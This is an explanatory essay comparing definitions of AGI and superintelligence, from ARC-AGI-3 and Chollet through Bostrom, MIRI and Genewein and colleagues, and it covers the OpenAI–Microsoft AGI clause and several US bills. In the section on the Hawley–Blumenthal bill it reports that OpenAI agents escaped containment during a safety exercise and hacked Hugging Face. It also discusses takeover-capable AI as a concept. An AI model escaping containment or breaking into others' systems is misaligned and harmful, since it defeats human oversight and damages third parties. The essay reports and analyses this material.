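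The score also measures efficiency only in actions, not in money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 99.9% run at about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers received $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 per game. Astra was therefore more efficient than the typical tester in actions but much less efficient in money. Prices will probably fall, but the definition doesn't specify which kind of efficiency should count.

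Experience before the test is harder to account for. Chollet's formula would count everything relevant that a model learned in training against it, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score covers only what the model does from the first move. Two models with the same score could therefore have had very different amounts of practice at similar games. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tries to limit this earlier experience by training a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. He argues that even the oldest version of the test is far from solved if the goal is to learn from little data. His model is much worse at the puzzles than the leading models, but by Chollet's definition it might not be much less intelligent.

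In 2019 Chollet thought that a program with human-level results on his puzzles could probably learn many other tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative. He compared this expectation to the hope in the 1970s that a champion-level chess computer would explain human thought. He also listed as a weakness of the test that nobody had checked whether its scores predicted performance on anything else.

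According to The Decoder, Chollet has more recently argued that a true AGI would solve ARC-AGI-3 without special preparation because ordinary people can. On this view, a system must pass the test to be an AGI, but passing does not prove that it is one. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, similarly called its ARC result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

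The foundation describes its tests as measuring the gap between AI and people, and it replaces them as the gap closes. Replacing them is consistent with treating each test as a requirement, though critics could fairly call it moving the goalposts. The series would end naturally when nobody could find more tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which may not be a task of that kind, since most people find it hard too. If the fourth test compares machines with unusually inventive people, its comparison group will differ from that of the first three.

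### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Another group accepts the emphasis on learning but wants to abandon the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026) that human intelligence isn't general, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to do, such as walking over rough ground. We overlook other tasks because we can't do them and rarely try. One example is navigating by echo, as bats do, which very few people can do at all well.

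Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable. It must describe something that could exist, it must not call a thing general when it isn't, and it must come with a way to measure progress. They find that all the well-known definitions fail:

| Definition | Failure | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human abilities are not general |
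| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| Morris and colleagues: human level or better on a wide range of tasks | Infeasible | Finite resources can't support so much ready-made skill |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals across all computable environments | Infeasible | There are far too many environments |
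| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), measured by how quickly a system learns. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. It needn't be good at everything at once. They expect specialists to outperform generalists, because a system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks has less for each, and they argue that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

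The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "unlimited", which is not how people use the word. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't treat animals. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because the belief that humans are general has led people to aim only at imitating humans. That is a sensible warning about goals, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory. The charge of infeasibility against Morris and colleagues also looks weak, because a wide range of human tasks is far narrower than all possible tasks.

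SAI has trouble with the same three criteria. Checking that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task requires a list of tasks at least as long as the one OpenAI's charter requires. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful, so the range of tasks beyond human ability is undefined. Measuring speed alone also brings back the problem Chollet started with, because a system already trained on a task will seem to learn it instantly. Chollet's formula corrects for this by counting priors, but the SAI measure as stated does not.

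DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was built only for protein folding and did extremely well at it, gives the case for specialists some support. The case is less convincing for the systems of late 2026, since general-purpose models now prove theorems, write software and play unfamiliar games. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many large models send each query to specialised parts of themselves, but if that counts as specialisation, their position is compatible with one system that does nearly everything.

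### Are human brains general?

Before the paper appeared, LeCun had been saying publicly that human intelligence is specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which nobody claims people have in Legg and Hutter's sense. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks brains are "extremely general" because, like Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

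Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people don't have unlimited time, memory or attention. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, in practice it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both arguments prove too much. A cheap home computer with enough memory can also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks it is intelligent on that account. So how readily a brain learns must matter too, not only its generality in Hassabis's sense. As for the other argument, most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and there are about $10^{308}$ rules for assigning a yes or no to each. Nearly all those rules are as arbitrary as a list of coin flips. No learner, human or machine, could master one without seeing almost every case, so failing at them is not a specifically human weakness.

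The disagreement is about problems that have a pattern, and the evidence on these is mixed. Chollet gives the example of drawing a route through a set of points. People are remarkably good at finding the shortest route when there are few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They handle puzzles about shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

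Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, yet people can climb Everest and swim the Channel. They would still die almost anywhere else in the universe. By analogy, Hassabis is right that brains can solve problems well beyond those that shaped them, and LeCun is right that this range has limits. People also extend it with tools. Few of us can multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads, but most can do it on paper, and people have written chess programs they can't beat. Chollet thinks such aids broaden human abilities only gradually and never make them universal.

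Most definitions of AGI depend on whether a machine is as broadly capable as people, and that comparison works whether people are very general or quite narrow. How general people are matters more for what might lie above AGI. If human abilities cover only a small part of the useful problems, a machine could go far beyond us by learning kinds of task that we can't do at all, as well as by doing ours better.

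## What counts as superintelligence

Depending on the definition, a superintelligent machine must far outdo the cleverest person alive, a large organisation or everyone together. Since the 1960s, definitions have tended to use larger and larger comparison groups, so a system that easily met the earliest definition could fall well short of the latest.

### Better than any one person

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this standard, the machine must be far better than the best person at every intellectual activity. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on.

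This argument requires much less than the definition does. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing AI could start the same process even if it wrote poetry badly. And no machine could meet the definition if "all" is taken literally. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw whenever both sides play well, so no machine can far surpass a careful ten-year-old at it.

Bostrom (1998) required superiority only in "practically every field" (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a revision of his 1997 paper). The fields he listed include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so the definition is hard to meet with mathematics and programming alone. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he didn't consider them intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have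 a conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" is vaguer than his 1998 phrase "best human brains", though he presumably still meant the best ones. According to *AI as IA* (2025), he also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one area and can't be used outside it. Without the qualifier "domain-specific", any good chess program would count as a superintelligence.

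The book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, compares the three kinds of improvement to a baker learning to bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

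So by 2014 a group could count as a superintelligence, but existing companies still didn't, because a superintelligence has to outperform them. Good (1962) had already suggested that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...". Whether to count one or several is a practical question now that a single model can work on millions of conversations at the same time.

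### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) define intelligence by what it does, which is to predict the world and steer it towards some outcomes rather than others. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. The stock market predicts share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, but each works only in a narrow domain.

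According to the supplement, prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming to be certain of rain averages 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the highest average, about −0.50. A forecast of 90% averages about −0.54, and a forecast of 100% averages minus infinity, because it sometimes gives zero probability to what happens. The logarithmic score also gives the same total whether the forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

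Good predictors with the same information should make similar predictions, but people who are good at steering events may steer them toward different outcomes because their goals differ. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled, for example, and nobody can judge how well either is doing without knowing what he wants. Measuring optimization power also requires knowing the optimizer's goals.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't drive the car. The objection is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky and Soares assess the two abilities separately, and their example of the stock market only predicts. They do argue that very good prediction requires some steering. For instance, a physicist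 who wants to predict something new may have to build an experiment and change the plan after finding that it needs stronger magnets. But one can reject this claim about how prediction works and still keep the definition.

The threshold for superintelligence comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* using the term for AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Unlike Good and Bostrom, they don't require a large margin, so a machine that was 1% better than the top specialist in nearly every field would qualify. But in the same passage they describe the machines that worry them as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher standard.

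MIRI elsewhere defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This covers more than cognitive ability, since an AI strategist on a computer with no network connection has hardly any military capacity, however good its plans are.

### Better than a large organisation

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially every mental task. No individual can do that, but a large group of experts could. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), he says superintelligence must outperform collective human expertise. As a bare minimum, he imagines many full AGIs, well coordinated and running at 100 times human speed.

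Genewein and colleagues propose a more detailed threshold. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence must reliably do better than this group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

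Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the best result that people could achieve, whether that comes from one exceptional person or from a team of the ideal size. They don't simply use the largest possible group because at some tasks a large group does worse than one person, and outperforming it shouldn't count as superintelligence. For example, twenty thousand novelists would probably write a worse novel together than one of them would alone.

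The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the experts could use any technology, they could match any superintelligence by building one of their own and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do this. The decade after 2010 provides some support for their view, since a much larger number of people, with steadily better chips, got only as far as GPT-3, which was well short of superintelligence.

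Genewein and colleagues fix the date for the experts' knowledge, however, without putting a matching limit on the information available to the machine. Suppose the task is to cure an inherited blood disease. The machine would start with detailed information about CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that researchers developed in 2012, while the experts would have to invent it. Some of the machine's lead would then come from what people discovered after 2010. Restricting the machine to information available in 2010 would remove this advantage, but it would also make the definition less useful for describing real systems, since developers train them on everything they can get.

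Nobody could run this comparison anyway. That matters little to Genewein and colleagues, because they see intelligence as a continuum that runs up to AIXI and want only a rough marker well above AGI. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to provide a criterion that testers could use. To reach the superintelligent level of his scale, a system must beat groups of experts by a statistical margin in every family of tasks. Testers could measure this, but the result would depend on which families they included, and requiring a win in every family raises the noughts and crosses problem again.

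Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system counts as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. Chess programs met this standard years after they met Good's, which in chess required only beating people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards, people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone. Today even a grandmaster's advice would probably make a top program play worse.

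They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, people might use AI to improve their own contribution, and so continue to add something long after the machine had passed the other threshold, which could make this definition much harder to meet. Second, the phrase suggests that people would no longer matter, although somebody would still have to decide which of the machine's results were useful or worthwhile.

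### Better than humanity

Since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, some people who work on AI risk have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence". It means AI so far ahead that humanity as a whole could not outthink it without a comparable leap in human abilities. The world's roughly nine million researchers alone are several hundred times as many people as the group that Genewein and colleagues imagine.

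The proposal is partly a response to people having begun to apply "superintelligence" to systems that are spectacular at some programming tasks but can't stay focused or apply the skill elsewhere. Its supporters would rather coin a clumsy term that nobody wants to borrow than argue over the meaning of a popular one. They also think the distinction matters for safety, because people might manage to build and control a system somewhat better than any individual, but a vastly superior one would be disastrous unless its goals were almost exactly right.

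Critics reply that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on the people as well as the AI. A system of modest ability might take over a world with poor computer security but fail in a well-defended one. If the concern is takeover, "takeover-capable AI" is a more accurate term, and such a system might not be superintelligent. The number of systems also matters, because a company could run thousands of moderately superhuman systems that were harmless individually but dangerous if they coordinated.

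Humanity as a whole is also a strange comparison group, since eight billion people have never worked together on anything. It seems more sensible to count only as much human intelligence as people could coordinate, but that amount changes with institutions and circumstances. For example, people could coordinate more of it with a year's warning than with none.

### Hard cases

Most of the definitions classify six difficult cases the same way. The table adds a seventh, a machine slightly better than the best person at every mental task, because it distinguishes the definitions more clearly.

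| Case | Good | Bostrom (2014) | Yudkowsky and Soares | Genewein and colleagues | Overwhelming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator | No | Only in arithmetic | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold | No | Only in protein folding | No | No | No |
| An AI that proves famous theorems but fails at everyday tasks | No | Only in mathematics | No | No | No |
| A large company | No | No | No | No | No |
| A million copies of a median person | No | Probably not | Probably not | Not at human speed | No |
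| A dog's mind run very fast | No | No | No | No | No |
| A machine slightly better than the best person at everything | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No |

The calculator and AlphaFold don't count as superintelligence because they are narrow, and Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold by name. AlphaFold might not even beat their hypothetical experts at its own task, because a few dozen people at DeepMind had built a very accurate version of it by the end of 2020, ten years after the 2010 cut-off. The DeepMind team used chips that didn't exist in 2010, but it also had far fewer than 20,000 people.

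The theorem-proving AI closely resembles real systems. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, AI has produced a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and an AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. In mathematics, the best systems may already be close to the level Genewein and colleagues describe, since many experts had worked on some of these problems for decades, though without much coordination. But they don't meet the definitions because they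 fall short in other areas, and they still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Someone could challenge that verdict because Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interests count. A mathematician who didn't care about floor plans or office politics might say that the machine excelled in every domain that mattered. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's 1998 list, which includes wisdom and social skills.

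A large company can't pass Genewein and colleagues' test, because it is roughly the standard they measure a machine against. Companies also think slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react immediately, but no faster than any other person could. The company was probably better than an individual at working out the procedures that put the employee there, but that may have taken it months or years.

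A million copies of a median person are harder to judge. If they studied different subjects for ten years, they would include competent nurses, plumbers and tax accountants, a breadth no individual could match. But Walmart employs about two million people, who have the advantage of being different from one another, and it isn't a superintelligence. The copies would have to coordinate far better than Walmart does to meet Bostrom's definition, and they would struggle to compete with 20,000 experts in theoretical physics. However, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems would amount to superintelligence if each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person.

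The dog analogy comes from the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), who asked in *Technological Singularity*, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Almost everyone agrees that it wouldn't, but they disagree about what this implies for minds above the human level.

### Whether quality differs from speed and numbers

Vinge used a comparison with dogs to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind run faster, and it could still be formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of the masters' weeks would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from us in more than speed, as we differ from dogs. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, repeated the argument about dogs but warned that the distinction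 might not be clear-cut.

Adding copies can fail in much the same way as adding speed. Suppose 101 chess players vote between two moves, each player independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, and the majority decides. The group will choose correctly about 98% of the time. But if the position is difficult enough that each player has only a 40% chance, the group will be right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore helps only when each player is more likely to be right than wrong. Copies of the same person would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from voting than independent players.

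Real crowds have done better than this might suggest. In 1999 Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves, and won only after a long struggle. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen could only draw against a crowd of more than 140,000. But both crowds, unlike a million copies of a median player, included strong players whose ideas the others could adopt.

The best evidence on the other side is probably human history. As far as anyone knows, brains have changed little in the past several thousand years, but in that time people went from simple counting to general relativity. They did it with larger populations, more time, writing and better instruments. If that was enough, perhaps a "quality" superintelligence would only reach the same discoveries sooner than people would. On this view the dog is a misleading example, because dogs can't use language or writing to build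 on each other's work, and there may be no comparable threshold above us.

A more theoretical argument is that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out by hand any program that a superintelligence runs. At one operation per second, a trillion operations would take about 32,000 years, though a fast enough mind might do the same work in much less time. The argument is weaker than it seems, because somebody would have to give the person the program, and the person could follow every step without understanding the result, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

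Bostrom's book offers a way to combine the two views. *Superintelligence 5* explains that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence that couldn't solve a problem itself might spend a few thousand subjective years designing a mind that could. The difference in quality would then be real but temporary. This assumes that the speed superintelligence, unlike the fast dog, is clever enough to do the research.

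Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible obstacle called the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. If so, they would be superhuman only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as now, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

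They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and thought to do it. The example is a good reason to think that a machine would need to observe the world and test its ideas, but it doesn't show that the machine would need a different kind of mind. Genewein and colleagues allow that a large collective might reach superintelligence even if the barrier kept each member near the human level.

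The history of science also offers some evidence about whether adding minds helps, though it is hard to interpret. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant said he had compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, because scientists can read only a tiny fraction of what their colleagues write. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. A graphene researcher said that the first, Nobel-winning experiments on the material were fairly simple, but that each of his own had been more complicated than the last. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

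If the problem is that scientists can't keep up with each other, copies of a machine that share memories directly could do far better than human scientists. If discoveries are getting harder instead, the copies would face the same difficulty, and a better mind might be worth more than another million ordinary ones.

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison between speed and quality. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every move needs about 35 times as much computation to search one move further ahead. Making it a thousand times faster lets it search only about two moves further, one by each player. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in almost every realistic domain, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. A program that is better at choosing which moves to consider can beat a much faster one.

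In principle, a fast enough program could play perfectly without that sense. The difference between quality and speed therefore looks like a difference in how much computation is needed, at least above the level of the dog. But the amount grows so quickly that for hard problems the difference is effectively one of kind. Researchers could test this on language models by giving an older model a thousand times as much thinking time, or a thousand copies of itself, and checking whether it catches up with a newer one. If it catches up on only some kinds of problem, the remaining gaps would be the best candidates for what Bostrom calls quality.

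## Definitions in contracts, laws and safety limits

Researchers can leave a borderline case undecided. Courts, regulators and business partners often can't, because somebody's payment or prison sentence depends on the answer.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI, which was founded as a nonprofit to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, insisted on this condition.

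The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it uses the definition in OpenAI's charter but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". With the singular, a thousand narrow programs that each did one job would no longer qualify. But the contract didn't define "most", and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early.

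A 2023 agreement apparently dealt with this worry by adding a profit threshold to the definition. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's standard, so a system would have to meet both.

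The threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, but it is a sensible contract term because Microsoft, one of those investors, would keep its rights until OpenAI could at least afford to pay it. The reported wording still left room for argument, since it set no time limit and required the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast. A system that could earn $5 billion a year, for example, would take 20 years to reach $100 billion. OpenAI could have called that system AGI on the first day, while Microsoft could have insisted on waiting until the full amount had been earned.

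On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement that removed most of what the panel's decision would have affected:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
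| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

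The October announcement didn't name the experts, explain who would choose them or state the definition they would apply. The panel could only verify a declaration of AGI after OpenAI made one, however capable the models became. Most of the consequences of a declaration gave OpenAI a reason to make one, but at least one gave it a reason not to. Before a declaration, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI only within limits on computing power, which a declaration would apparently have lifted.

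In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later, their new agreement made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement did not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also says the phrase appears to refer to the clause, and puts the payments at 20% of revenue. Brockman said at Astra's launch that the term AGI no longer had a role in the contract, which supports this reading.

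Astra appeared just over four months after the clause ended. If the clause had survived, the panel might have had to choose between GDPval, on which AI was already outperforming professionals, and the Remote Labor Index, on which it still failed most projects. A fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on that choice. A date and a maximum payment are much easier to check than whether AI has reached AGI.

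Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A company can define a research goal after setting it, but it would normally define a contract's terms before signing.

### Definitions in bills and campaigns

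The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a public appeal with no legal force. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable (quoted by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026, in a draft bill on data centres). The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all mental tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, which are very different standards, but no present system meets either.

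Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a lower bar in a bill they had introduced a month earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
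- It can match or exceed human mental performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and put humanity in serious danger of a new kind.

Because matching people is enough for the second condition, this definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI. A lawyer could argue that Astra qualifies. It works through long tasks on a computer without help, and if "human" means the average adult, it may well match people in most mental domains. The third condition is harder to assess because "potentially" and "could plausibly" are so easy to satisfy. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents circumvented human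 control, but breaking into another company's computers is not self-modification. An opposing lawyer could add that a system that fails most freelance projects is hardly "effective" in open-ended environments.

The bill's duties apply to any developer whose system took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, whether or not it is superintelligent, so the outcome of that argument matters little here. These developers must take part in a government testing programme before deploying the system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence mainly sets out what the programme should look out for. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

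A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment of training text. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. However, the number of operations doesn't directly measure what a model can do. As training methods become more efficient, developers can build equally capable models that stay below the threshold. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, but Congress must approve it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) nevertheless welcomed the bill and found only small problems with it.

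Lawfare notes that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 doesn't define AGI, although an earlier version did. The earlier definition, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, required only the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Section 1535 of the act, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, with a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The bill text that DefenseScoop (2025) quoted shortly before enactment covers systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI.

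The reference to existing systems is ambiguous. If "existing" means existing when the act passed, Astra is well within the committee's remit. If it means existing when somebody reads the act, no system can ever be within the remit, because every system counts as existing once it is built. The ambiguity probably won't worry the committee, since its job is to think ahead and a loose definition doesn't hinder that.

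In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and forced dissolution for companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human mental performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. As in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a system that could easily be modified to meet the first test also counts.

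The first test is roughly the second Hawley–Blumenthal condition without the other two, and with "most" weakened to "a broad range". Astra would probably meet it. Even GPT-5 scored at least nine out of ten in three of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, and three might be a broad enough range.

The sponsors probably don't mean this. Their bill bans superintelligence permanently, requires a new agency to supervise its destruction, and separately pauses other advanced AI development until the agency has written its rules. If the leading models were already superintelligent, there would be little left to pause. Courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, so a judge might look for a narrower reading, but nothing in the summary supports one. The full text may be more precise, but Sanders and Casar had not released it when they announced the bill, according to Axios.

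Their second test is about a machine's ability to achieve goals and doesn't compare the machine with people. It is close to "takeover-capable AI", the term that critics of "overwhelming superintelligence" prefer, and it fits the sponsors' worry better than the first test does. But nobody can check whether a system meets this test by letting the system try.

None of these definitions fills all five blanks:

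| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Level | Must it act without help? | Could Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Essentially all mental tasks | Significantly better | Not stated | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Human" performance | Most domains or tasks | Equal or better | Yes, for long stretches | Arguably |
| Defence act, earlier version | "Human intelligence" | Most mental tasks | Potentially equal or better | Not stated | Arguably |
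| Defence act, as passed | Existing systems | Not stated | More advanced | Not stated | Depends on the date |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first test | "Human" performance | A broad range | Equal or better | Not stated | Probably |

Every row leaves open what resources a system may use. That may be sensible for a law about danger, since an ability that is very expensive this year could be cheap next year. But both bills use the phrase "easily be modified", which raises the question of what resources a modification can take and still count as easy. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, which is about as easy as a modification can be. A year of further training would presumably not count as "easy", and many possible modifications fall between the two.

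### "Superintelligence" as a brand

While campaigners were trying to ban superintelligence, companies were using the word to name their products and departments. In mid-2025 Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a revised deal with OpenAI left Microsoft free to compete directly. Microsoft calls its own aim "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman has described as AI that stays within limits and often specialises in a field such as medicine. Bostrom would call such a specialised system a domain-specific superintelligence if it were good enough, but the statement's signatories wouldn't call it a superintelligence.

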